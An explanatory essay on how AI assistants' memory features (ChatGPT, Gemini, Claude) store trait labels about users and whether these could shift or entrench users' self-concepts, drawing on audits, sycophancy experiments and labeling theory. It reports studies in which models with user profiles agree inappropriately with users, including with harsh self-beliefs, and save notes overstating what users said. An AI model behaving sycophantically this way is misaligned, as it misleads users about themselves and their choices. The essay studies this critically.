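# Can an AI assistant's memory of its users change how they see themselves?

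## How assistants remember people, and what it would mean for memory to change a self-concept

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude keep information about their users between conversations and use it in later ones. The companies call this feature *memory*. Much of the information is practical, like a job title or a food allergy, but some of it concerns character. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT memory entry that a user "has a fear of failure", particularly over major career decisions. A user's *profile* is the description that builds up in this way and feeds back into the assistant's answers.

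A profile might change how someone sees themselves. It might also keep their view of themselves from changing, which would be harder to notice. No published study seems to have followed users for months to find out, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes from audits of what assistants store, research on labeling, experiments in which psychologists tell people what they are like, and work on recommender systems, which also select by past behavior.

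### What a self-concept is, and how psychologists measure it

A person's *self-concept* is what they believe about their own traits, abilities and character. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self, describes the self at its broadest as a person's internal concept of who they are. According to the review, people rely on this concept to make sense of their past and plan what they do next, so a change in it could affect more than their answers to a questionnaire.

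A person's self-concept can differ from their personality, which is the set of traits they actually have. *Toward a Glossary of Self-related Terms* cites as evidence the gaps between how people rate themselves on personality inventories and how those close to them rate them. Self-concept also differs from self-esteem. In the glossary's shorthand, self-concept answers "Who am I?" and self-esteem answers "Do I like myself?" For example, the belief "I rarely finish things" is part of someone's self-concept, while feeling worthless about it is part of their self-esteem.

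Mood is more fleeting than either, though the boundary is not sharp. *What Students Think They Feel Differs from What They Really Feel* starts from the expectation that students' beliefs about their academic ability will affect their answers about how they *usually* feel but have little effect on their reports of how they feel right now. Self-esteem also fluctuates in the short term. Researchers used to dismiss these fluctuations as measurement error, according to *The Self-esteem Stability Scale (SESS) for Cross-Sectional Direct Assessment of Self-esteem Stability*, but a growing number of newer studies measure them for their own sake.

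Researchers usually measure self-concept with a questionnaire on which people rate themselves trait by trait. *How I See and Feel About Myself*, a study of autistic and non-autistic adults, used one with 36 items, each scored from 1 (never or almost never true) to 7 (always or almost always true). The items fall under six headings, including "task accomplishment" (for example, "productive") and "vulnerability" ("lacks confidence"). The study measured self-esteem separately, with the ten-item Rosenberg scale. Other studies would do well to separate the two as well, because Rosenberg scores correlate at −0.55 with measures of mood in autistic adults (presumably negative because those measures count symptoms). A study that used self-esteem as a stand-in for self-concept would therefore reflect people's current mood to a considerable degree.

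Researchers measure change in self-concept by giving people the same questionnaire more than once. *Better self-concept, better future choices* did this at three points around a training program for adolescents. It measured self-esteem and *self-concept clarity*, which is how stable and consistent a person's view of themselves is. One clarity item reads "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another." Clarity could be useful for studying assistants, because an assistant's stored description of someone might make them surer of how they rate themselves without changing the rating.

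When someone fills in the same questionnaire about themselves twice, some of the change in their score is noise. Scores on the Rosenberg self-esteem scale correlate at 0.84 over four weeks, which is good for a questionnaire, but a researcher can still learn very little from one person's small rise or fall. Some beliefs about oneself are probably also easier to change than others. *Measuring changes in self-concept*, an evaluation of questionnaires for people having acupuncture, cites a view of the self-concept as a collection of self-representations, some core and some peripheral, all of which can change. A line in an assistant's profile of a user is more likely to change "I'm bad at languages" than "I'm a decent person".

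### From a remark to an answer

Maya, an invented user, asks an assistant in March to help plan her evenings and mentions in passing that she has abandoned two courses. Her profile later contains the line "struggles to finish what she starts". Four steps connect her remark to the answers she gets afterwards. Products carry out these steps differently, and some barely have the second step.

1. Extraction. A language model processes what Maya wrote, during the chat or after it, and picks out what may be useful later. At this point the entry could be as modest as "has dropped two courses".
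2. Synthesis. A model merges material from many chats into a shorter description. Here an event can become a trait, since one general sentence takes less room than several particular ones.
3. Insertion. When Maya opens a new chat, the software places the description, or the parts that look relevant, in the model's *context*: the text that the model receives before it produces an answer. The model itself stays the same. Only its input has grown.
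4. Effect on the answer. The model's output depends on everything in the context. Maya asks about a nine-month accounting certificate, and the answer recommends a two-week taster.

In the spring of 2025, the programmer Simon Willison got an unusually clear look at the last two steps. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) gives a prompt that made ChatGPT print the summary it held on its user. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that the software inserts this summary at the start of every new chat. His own summary covered database programming and a fondness for pelicans. It also generalized about him, with lines such as "User frequently cross-validates information", and classed 30 of his last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad.

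He had already run into the effect. When he gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog and asked for a pelican costume, it also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town the profile gave as his location. He also had to rerun an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, after realizing that his location was available from earlier chats. Both intrusions were easy to notice, but it would be harder to notice a slightly less ambitious suggestion of the kind Maya gets.

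### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small portion of users in February 2024, and the feature launched in April. Willison (2024), in a short post with the same title, explained that OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio", and whatever the model addressed to that tool became a note that appeared in its context in later conversations. Users could read the notes and delete them one at a time. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes these *saved memories* as dependent on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, but in the sample that Dash and colleagues audited, ChatGPT had saved most entries without an explicit request.

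In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the list. The summary Willison printed out came from this system. Paying users got it first, and in June 2025 free users got a lighter version that gave only short-term continuity. OpenAI now counts the April release as the first version of *dreaming*, its name for a background process that synthesizes a memory from a user's chat history.

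A much-expanded version of dreaming followed on June 4, 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Dreaming had previously supplemented the saved list, but it is now the basis of every user's memory and also revises entries over time. Users can open a memory summary and correct it, but the summary is incomplete, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can leave out details that matter less, that come from sources ChatGPT does not show individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". Someone like Maya could have read every saved note in 2024, but in 2026 she can read only the summary, and a line about her character could shape the answers she gets without appearing there.

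Google (2026) says in its privacy information that Gemini also refers to past chats and uses them to generate personalized insights. In November 2026, Google began rolling out its own memory summary. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it sorts what Gemini has stored into categories such as background, relationships and work. Users can edit or remove details and view a history of changes. Officially, only adult subscribers in the United States have access, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

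Gemini's more unusual feature is an import tool, which *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced in March 2026. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, gets a summary of what it has on them, and pastes that into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) points out that the pasted text in Google's own mock-up describes itself as "a durable synthesis". So a description of a user can outlast the product that generated it. If Maya switches assistants, "struggles to finish what she starts" may carry over without the two courses it was based on, unless she also uploads her full chat history, which Google allows too.

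Anthropic's earlier memory system, which reached all Claude users in March 2026 according to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*, condensed a person's chats into a single summary and refreshed it every 24 hours. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced it for most users. Claude now saves individual topics during the chat, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains, and memory is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* presents the topics as a list of short files and states that everything Claude remembers is in that list. Anthropic is promising more here than OpenAI does about its summary.

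Claude also leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user switches them on, and then shows a notice each time it saves one. Google says that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalize answers when memory is on. Neither policy would do much to keep the line about Maya's follow-through out of memory, because follow-through is not sensitive in the way that health is, and Anthropic lists "working style" as part of the everyday context that Claude keeps. A trait like this can be stored in a topic file as easily as in a synthesis.

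### Four links

A *trait label* is a statement in a profile about what a person is like in general. The idea that memory changes self-concepts is a chain of four claims about these labels, and different evidence bears on each claim.

1. The system forms a trait label. Audits of stored memories can settle how often this happens, and so can studies of the software. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compared AI companions and assistants, found that they share their memory mechanisms and differ in what those mechanisms may record. Some store what the user said. Others also store what the system concluded about the user, which may be mistaken and which the user never confirmed. (Not every companion does this. One called N.E.K.O stores only chats that the user joined in, along with any corrections they made.) Users' own reports help as well. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational companion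 with memory, one participant found that activities they had mentioned as occasional had turned into recurring assumptions, which is Maya's case almost exactly. Nine participants described corrections that did not last, or gave up correcting.

2. The label reaches the user. It can do so in two ways. A *stated label* is one that Maya reads or is told. She might open her memory summary, or type "What do you know about me?", the prompt that Google suggests for bringing up Gemini's. The notice with which ChatGPT introduced its April 2025 upgrade even offered "Describe me based on our chats" as a sample prompt, as Gaertner records. An *acted-on label* is one that she never sees but that changes how the assistant treats her, as when the taster course takes the place of the certificate. Product documentation shows where stated labels can turn up. For acted-on labels, researchers have to put the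 same question to an assistant with and without the profile and compare the answers. Users can't easily do this for themselves: ChatGPT lists sources under some personalized answers, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response.

3. The user's self-concept or conduct moves toward the label. This is the link that psychology has most to say about, through research on labeling in courts, clinics and schools, and through experiments that hand people a description of themselves and then measure what they believe. Nearly all of that evidence concerns stated labels. An acted-on label would have to work by a longer route. If the assistant keeps steering Maya to short and easy courses, she may end up with a record of short and easy courses and draw her own conclusions from it. Her conduct would then have changed before her self-concept did, and she could sincerely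 deny that anybody had ever called her a quitter.

4. The new conduct feeds the next profile. Maya takes the taster and mentions it, and the next synthesis has one more reason to keep the line. Mathematical models can show when a loop like this settles down and when it runs away, and long studies of recommender systems show how strong comparable loops have been in practice. There is also some evidence that memory increases the supply of raw material. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), which followed people over repeated sessions with an AI, those who perceived more memory tended to disclose more about themselves the next time. That measure was of *perceived* memory, though, and it rose with familiarity and enjoyment, so it says little about what the software had actually stored. It also leaves open whether what people disclose drifts toward what the system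 already holds.

The first three links are enough for a one-off change, and the fourth could make it last. Only new behavior that fits the label would be evidence that the fourth link held. A label still in the profile in December is not enough, because it may be an entry that nobody has updated since March.

### Shift and entrenchment

A label could affect a self-concept in two ways. In a *shift*, the self-concept moves toward the label. For example, Maya thought of herself as fairly reliable, and comes to think of herself as someone who doesn't finish things. In *entrenchment*, the self-concept changes less, or more slowly, than it would have without the stored label. In this case, Maya already had doubts about herself in March and would have outgrown them over the year if the label hadn't reinforced them. Flattering labels can also cause entrenchment, since a profile that calls someone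 disciplined might delay their noticing that they no longer are.

There is some reason to take entrenchment at least as seriously as shift. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) draws on psychological work that says people keep reorganizing memories of their own lives around their current goals and self-concept, whereas many AI systems organize memory around the goals of the firm. Once Maya has finished a course or two, her memory of the abandoned ones will probably fade or become a funny story about a bad year, but a stored sentence about them will stay the same unless some process rewrites it.

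The trouble is that entrenchment looks like nothing happening. Suppose Maya rates herself on task accomplishment, on the seven-point scale, in March and again in December. The numbers are made up:

| | March | December, without the label | December, with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Entrenchment | 4 | 6 | 4 |

In both rows the effect of the label is the same kind of quantity,

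$$\text{effect} = x_{\text{with}} - x_{\text{without}},$$

where $x$ is the December rating. It comes to −1 in the first row and −2 in the second. But a researcher can only ever observe one of Maya's two Decembers. If it is the one with the label, the first row shows a drop from 4 to 3, which at least invites a question (and may have another cause, since people lose confidence for all sorts of reasons). The second row shows a 4 and another 4. The larger effect is the one that leaves no trace in her record.

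Detecting entrenchment therefore requires a comparison group. Researchers have to follow people whose assistant has memory and similar people whose assistant does not, for long enough that the second group has time to change. Psychologists can look for shift in an afternoon, by giving randomly chosen people a description and measuring their self-ratings an hour later. They can't test for entrenchment that quickly, because they are looking for a change that failed to occur.

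Averages would also mislead. If half the profiles in a study contain "struggles to finish" and half contain "very persistent", the effects on task accomplishment could cancel out, so researchers have to measure each person's change against that person's own label. People without memory have no label, but researchers could generate profiles from their chats and withhold those profiles from the assistant. The chats would often still exist, since turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete them, and OpenAI notes that the system may build new memories from them if the user turns it back on. Comparing users who left memory on with users who turned it off would be much weaker, because people who dislike the idea of a profile may differ from the rest in the very ways the study is trying to measure.

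Staggered releases come closer to an experiment. The April 2025 upgrade went to ChatGPT's paying users except those in the European Economic Area and the UK, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*. For a while, otherwise similar subscribers had or lacked the new memory depending on where they lived. Countries differ in other ways too, but comparing how each group changed over the same months would remove the differences that stay constant. That comparison requires trait ratings of both groups from before the release, which nobody seems to have collected.

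## What deployed memory records, and how it changes the assistant's answers

The first two links in the chain are whether the assistant's memory stores a trait label about someone like Maya and whether that label changes the answers she gets. Both concern software, so researchers can test them without waiting for users to see themselves differently.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant requested a copy of their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. The files include the messages ChatGPT sent to its "bio" tool, which saves memories, so the researchers could recover each memory and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 participants, an average of about 32 each.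 The other 15 participants had none.

In the best-known result, ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without a request from the user. To identify requests, the researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget", and only 84 entries followed a message that contained one. This method can mistake a question like "How do I save for a house?" for a request, and it can miss a real request like "From now on, call me Sam". The listed terms are also in English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search missed four out of every five requests, about 80% of the entries would still be unrequested.

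When ChatGPT saved a memory, even one the user hadn't requested, it could show a notice in the chat with the new entry written out underneath. If the entry labeled a trait, users who read the notice saw that label stated as soon as ChatGPT saved it.

The researchers also found psychological content in 52% of the entries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, coded the entries for seven kinds of mental state, such as emotions, desires and beliefs, then made a second pass to discard any that the entry's wording didn't support. Two of the researchers coded a sample by hand and agreed with each other 96% of the time and with GPT-4o 93% of the time. Those rates are less impressive than they look, because they are averages that include some very rare categories. Non-literal language, for example, turned up in about 1% of all entries, so a coder who never marked it would be right about 99% of the time. The participants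 had also been chatting with GPT-4o, so if it has blind spots about what counts as a fair description of someone, they could affect both the entries and the coding.

GPT-4o did worse at identifying personal data as the GDPR defines it, matching the researchers' judgments 74% of the time. It found such data in 28% of the entries. Much of this was ordinary information such as names, though a press account, CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), described all of it as sensitive. The GDPR's special categories, which include health and religion, appeared in 7% of entries. Even so, 35% of the participants had health information in memory.

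### Traits, passing states and plain facts

None of the seven categories is for traits, so the 52% is not a count of trait labels. Desires were the most common kind of psychological content, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries, followed by intentions (16%), emotions (14%) and beliefs (11%). An entry could fall into several categories. Beliefs include a person's self-concept as well as their values and worldview, so entries about self-concept make up at most about 6% of the full set.

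Trait labels could be in any of the categories, though, or in none. The entry about a user's fear of failure describes an emotion but also reads like a trait. Maya's line, "Struggles to finish what she starts", doesn't mention a mental state, and the researchers told GPT-4o to mark mental states only where the wording stated or implied them. A line like hers may therefore be in the other 48%, which includes job titles and pets' names.

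Dash and colleagues print several kinds of entry. One makes a general statement about how someone lives, "User relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT", and goes on to give money and poor access to doctors as the reasons. Another records a passing state, loneliness, and rightly includes the words "at times". A third notes that a user had just learned what a Gantt chart was. Nobody has counted how many of the 2,050 entries belong to each kind. Trait labels are probably a minority, since so many entries record desires, but even one is enough to make a profile matter.

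Dash and colleagues place most of this material between momentary states and stable traits, among what personality psychologists call *characteristic adaptations*, the goals and plans that shape how someone behaves over a stretch of their life. Desires and intentions account for nearly 90% of the psychological entries, and the researchers conclude that ChatGPT favors durable information. However, they classed entries as durable by category, without checking how long any desire or intention had lasted. One participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. That counts as a desire, but he may have forgotten about it within days.

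All of these entries come from the saved list, which dreaming replaced as the basis of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, so the percentages may no longer hold. The audit gives a rough hint of what a wider search of people's chats would find. ChatGPT had saved something after only about one in eleven messages in the conversations studied. When the researchers trained smaller models to imitate its choices and ran them on a much larger set of messages, the share of entries with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. The increase is small, but the smaller models still wrote one entry per message, without the synthesis across messages that can turn a record of events into a description of a trait.

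### Faithful to the conversation, false about the person

Dash and colleagues conclude that most memories represent the user's conversations faithfully, citing a figure of 84%. This is the average share of the words in an entry that also appear in the record of what came before. The share is 47% if that record is only the user's latest message, and 63% if it also includes the user's earlier messages in the same conversation. Adding memories that ChatGPT had already written raises it to 70% and then 84%. The researchers suggest that old entries may influence new ones, which would be a small feedback loop inside the software that requires no action from the user.

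The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the record. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a participant had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT had saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a good guess, but the participant may have been asking for someone else.

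None of these measures tests whether an entry is true of the person. Suppose Maya, on a bad evening, types "I struggle to finish what I start." The entry "struggles to finish what she starts" would score very well on word overlap and get top marks from GPT-4o. It could still be false, because it leaves out that she said it once and in a bad mood.

A memory could also mislead when every remark behind it is accurate, because people don't bring a fair sample of their lives to an assistant. They tend to bring problems. Say that Maya finishes eight of the ten things she starts in a year. She mentions an unfinished project with probability 0.5, since she wants help with it, and a finished one with probability 0.05. The expected share of unfinished projects among those she mentions is then

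$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{2 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 0.05} = \frac{1}{1.4} \approx 71\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but an error in this direction seems hard to avoid. Even an assistant that perfectly recorded everything she told it would have a record of someone who leaves most things unfinished.

There is also evidence that saved notes can overstate what a user said. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 scripted tasks on each of 16 models, using two programs that let a model keep its own notes on a user. The user makes a claim in the first chat, and a second chat begins with only the notes carried over. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording a passing opinion as a stable preference. The claims concerned preferences and social situations, not trait labels, but the same process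 could turn "I feel this way tonight" into "the user is like this."

Corrections tend to get lost as well. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, fed conversations in which a user holds a mistaken view to three commercial memory systems. They then asked models questions that the models could answer correctly without any memory, and counted how often the answer switched to the user's mistake. With a system called Mem0, models switched on 43.7% of moral questions when the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user, and on 42.1% when it had pushed back. The pushback made almost no difference, apparently because Mem0 hadn't kept it. When the user had accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. So if Maya calls herself a quitter and the assistant replies that two dropped courses prove very little, a system like Mem0 may keep the self-criticism and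 lose the reply. Her best protection is to take the remark back herself. (Another of the systems, Zep, did better, with a drop from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant pushed back.)

### Rewriting the question

Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that tries to stop personal information from reaching memory. It uses the models they had trained to imitate ChatGPT's memory. Before the user sends a message, the tool predicts what ChatGPT might save from it, warns about anything sensitive, and offers a version without the personal part. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting.

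They tested the rewrites on about 36 messages. By GPT-4o's ratings, 94% to 100% of the rewrites revealed less about the user, depending on how the researchers had set up the model. The researchers found that about nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The approach works less well for personal questions. Maya could get decent general advice by asking how people finish long courses, but to ask whether she should sign up for a nine-month certificate, she would have to say something about herself, because her history matters to the answer. The tool also looks for personal data as the GDPR defines it, so it might not flag a remark about follow-through.

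### What a profile does to personal advice

A label in memory may change how the assistant treats its user. Most of the research on this concerns *sycophancy*, an AI model's excessive agreement with a user or excessive mirroring of their views or self-image. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied it using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used the researchers' chatbot in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had a model condense each student's conversations into a memory profile of up to 20 sentences. They specifically asked the model to describe the user's personality, so these profiles probably contained many more trait labels than ChatGPT's saved list.

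To measure agreement, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten writers had behaved badly. In one story, the writer leaves a friend stranded in an airport for 17 hours and goes to a hotel. Five models answered each story with and without a student's context. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the writer had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

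| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are in percentage points. Gemini found no fault in 30% of cases without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one. For three of the models, a short description of the student had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from.

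The profile's content may not have caused the increase in agreement. Each profile came with an instruction to answer based on the user's personality, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the information. They also found that, for the two models they checked, agreement didn't depend significantly on how well the model had understood the student's personality, and that three models became more agreeable even after long, impersonal conversations unrelated to any student.

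*From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, separated these explanations more cleanly. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to an invented person and designed to invite agreement. Fourteen models answered each message under 13 conditions. The conditions varied whether a one-paragraph profile came before the message and whether it described the right person. They also varied whether a long conversation came first and what it was about. The researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model went along with a claim it should have corrected or doubted.

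The right person's profile, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The wrong person's profile raised it by 0.35 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, and a long conversation about science and coding lowered it slightly. In this test, then, a personal description had little effect unless it fitted the message. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the study by Jain and colleagues, who told the models to personalize and used stories unrelated to the students, which left little for a profile to fit. An instruction to personalize may make a model more agreeable about everything, while a relevant profile may make it more agreeable about the things the profile covers.

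Meta's most relevant result here concerns messages in which users express beliefs about themselves. Without a profile, the models inappropriately went along with 29.8% of these, compared with 16.6% of factual claims. The matching profile added about 6 percentage points. These beliefs can be too harsh as well as too flattering, so a model is also being sycophantic if it agrees when Maya says she has never been capable of finishing anything.

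The profile's effect shrank to 3.87 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, and to 1.82 points when that conversation was with the same person. It also ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the people were synthetic and the messages were deliberately awkward.

### Why mirroring depends on a correct guess

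Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror a user's political views. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, proposed a US government policy on each of ten topics, once with the student's conversation history (they didn't test memory profiles here) and once without. The students rated how close each answer was to their own views on a four-point scale. On average, the history made no significant difference. But the students had also rated how well each model could guess their politics. When they rated a guess very accurate, the model's answers were between a quarter and half a point closer to their views than when the model had declined to guess.

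Part of the reason is that a model can't mirror a view it hasn't worked out. The rest follows from the measurement. Let $a_0$ be the position of the answer that a model gives without context, $g$ its guess at the user's view, and $k$ (between 0 and 1) how strongly it leans toward that guess. The personalized answer is then

$$a = a_0 + k(g - a_0).$$

Suppose views run from 0 to 10, the neutral answer is at 5, the student is at 8, and $k$ is 0.5. If the model guesses that the student is at 8, its answer moves to 6.5 and the student rates it as closer to their own view. If it guesses 2, the answer moves to 3.5 and the student rates it as further away. The model personalizes the answer by the same amount in both cases, but only the correct guess registers as mirroring. Across a mix of correct and wrong guesses, the average change in rating can be close to zero. This fits the finding that students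 rated the answers with and without their history differently in 48% of pairs, even though the average rating hardly moved.

If models handle trait labels the way they handle political ones, the effect on a user's self-concept would depend on whether the label is accurate. An assistant that leans toward an accurate label would tend to entrench the user's existing self-concept, while one that leans toward a false label would shift it, if it had any effect. This is an extrapolation from politics to character, and nobody has tested it.

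### Memory in the wrong place

Profiles also affect answers to unrelated questions. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) built 1,700 test cases for what they call over-personalization. They started from long simulated dialogues and derived profiles of the 20 speakers. The cases cover irrelevance (a person who likes cooking asks about web protocols and gets a reference to cooking), repetition and sycophancy. Across six models and four kinds of memory, each model's overall score was 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it.

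Scores fell most on irrelevance, which measures whether a model keeps personal details out of completely unrelated answers. GPT-4o Mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it. The memory systems retrieved material even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models gave that material more than twice as much weight, for its length, as they gave the user's question. Willison's unwanted "Half Moon Bay" sign looks like an example of this.

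Repetition may matter more for a self-concept. Hu and colleagues asked several different questions around each of a user's interests, converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and scored variety as

$$S = 1 - \bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between pairs of answers. For GPT-4o Mini the score fell from 72 to between 54 and 63 (on a scale of 100) once it had memory. A user with a strong label in their profile might therefore run into it again and again, in answers about quite different things. The simplest kind of memory, which looks up relevant passages of past dialogue, did less damage overall than the systems that summarize a user or build up a picture of their character, as ChatGPT's now does.

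One of the sycophancy tests used questions about events the user had never mentioned. A model did well if it said there was no record of them. GPT-4o Mini scored 68 without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. So an assistant with memory might agree that Maya has "always" been like this, even when it has records of only two courses.

The models tested in OP-Bench are now old, and its questions are synthetic. Hu and colleagues' most effective fixes brought gains of up to 20%, but they often made the models worse at using memory when it was wanted.

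### Newer models

GPT 5.1's clean result in the student study raised the possibility that the problem was going away. Later tests are mixed. Bensal and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken view on 5.7% of moral questions when it had the full conversation, and on 41.2% when it had only Mem0's extracts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2%. On science questions GPT-5.2 barely moved, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Judgments about character are more like the moral questions, since there is no textbook answer to hold on to. (Memory also helped when the user had been right: on moral questions that models had first answered wrongly, accurate memories corrected 72% to 87% of the answers.)

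Mao and colleagues tested the newest models of any of these studies, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. They measured how often answers in the second chat still relied on the user's claim from the first. They tested more than one generation of four of the model families, and the table gives that rate under the two note-keeping programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

| Older model → newer model | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
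|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6-Sol | 71% → 15% | 53% → 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro → V4.1-Flash | 73% → 16% | 56% → 10% |
| GLM-5.1 → GLM-5.3 | 70% → 24% | 21% → 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 → M3 | 37% → 35% | 76% → 36% |

Most of these are large improvements, partly because some newer models save less. Under Hermes-Agent, GPT-6-Sol saved the claim in 20% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 59%. Across all models, answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. The failure rate of the newer generations also more than doubled when the claim was saved. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the note, since models may save the claims they are most likely to rely on anyway. When the researchers directly edited one model's stored notes, failures within the same subject fell only from about 37% to 31%. Firmly telling the agent not to save the claim worked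 better, reducing failures to the level of runs in which it had saved nothing.

The tests included no Claude model. The program around the model mattered about as much as the model: GLM-5.1's result was 70% in one program and 21% in another. So we can't infer from results in Hermes-Agent how GPT-6-Sol behaves inside ChatGPT, with OpenAI's own memory.

### From sycophancy to self-concept

The memory that ChatGPT had until June 2026 stored statements about what users are like, mostly without users asking it to, though how many such statements it stored is unknown. In experiments where researchers supplied the memory, the information about the user changed the answers of most models they tested, sometimes drastically, and in ways the user could not easily have noticed.

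A label that the assistant acts on could therefore plausibly reach the user through sycophancy. Suppose Maya tells the assistant that she is thinking of dropping the accounting certificate because she isn't the type to see things through. Without a profile of her, the assistant might ask what has gone wrong this time, but with one it is somewhat more likely to agree that something shorter would suit her. She hasn't seen the label, and the assistant's opinion seems independent of her own even though it is partly based on hers. Users of companion AIs who told interviewers that their AI had fixed them as "introverted" may have noticed something similar.

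None of these studies measured whether any of this changes what people believe about themselves. Jain and colleagues came close to measuring it, though unintentionally. At the end of their two-week study, they showed each student a paragraph about the student's personality, which a model had inferred from the conversations, and asked how accurate it was. Most said it was somewhat or very accurate. If the survey had also asked the students to rate their own traits before and after reading the paragraph, the study would have been an experiment on stated labels.

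## Labeling theory and its tests in courts, clinics and schools

Sociologists have argued since the 1930s that calling someone a certain kind of person can help make them one. This idea, *labeling theory*, began with juvenile delinquents and spread to psychiatric patients, and psychologists have tested a very similar idea in schools. Maya's profile is much milder than a criminal record. But researchers in these fields have spent decades measuring what happens to people after somebody labels them, so their work is a good starting point for the third link in the chain, between a label and a change in the person.

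### The theory from Tannenbaum to Hacking

In *Crime and the Community* (1938), Frank Tannenbaum described boys who saw breaking windows, climbing over roofs and stealing from pushcarts as fun, while their neighbors saw it as evil. He argued that over time the neighbors went from condemning the acts to condemning the boy, who came to see himself as they did. EBSCO's guide to the theory quotes his account of this "process of tagging", which evokes "the very traits that are complained of". A memory system similarly goes from describing acts to describing the person when it records two dropped courses as "struggles to finish what she starts".

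In 1951, Edwin Lemert drew the theory's main distinction, between primary and secondary deviance. *Primary deviance* is the original rule-breaking, which can have many causes and usually doesn't change how a person sees themselves. *Secondary deviance* comes after other people have reacted, when the person has taken on the role of a deviant and acts accordingly. The distinction also applies to acts that break no rules, such as dropping a course. Maya may have dropped hers because her shifts at work changed, but she might later decide against enrolling in another because she has come to see herself as someone who doesn't finish.

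Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) shifted attention to the people who make and enforce the rules. For Becker, an act is deviant only because others treat it as deviant, and two people who do the same thing can have very different lives afterward if only one of them gets caught. A label like "addict" can become a *master status*, which affects how others treat a person more than anything else about them. Employers refuse to hire the addict, who then has no honest way to pay for drugs and turns to crime.

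Thomas Scheff took the theory furthest, in *Being Mentally Ill* (1966). He argued that many people behave strangely at some point and most stop. A few get a diagnosis, often when they are confused and suggestible. Everyone learns in childhood how a mad person is supposed to behave, and doctors and relatives reward the patient for accepting that role and punish attempts to leave it. On this account, the label is the main reason a passing episode becomes a long illness, which would be an extreme case of entrenchment.

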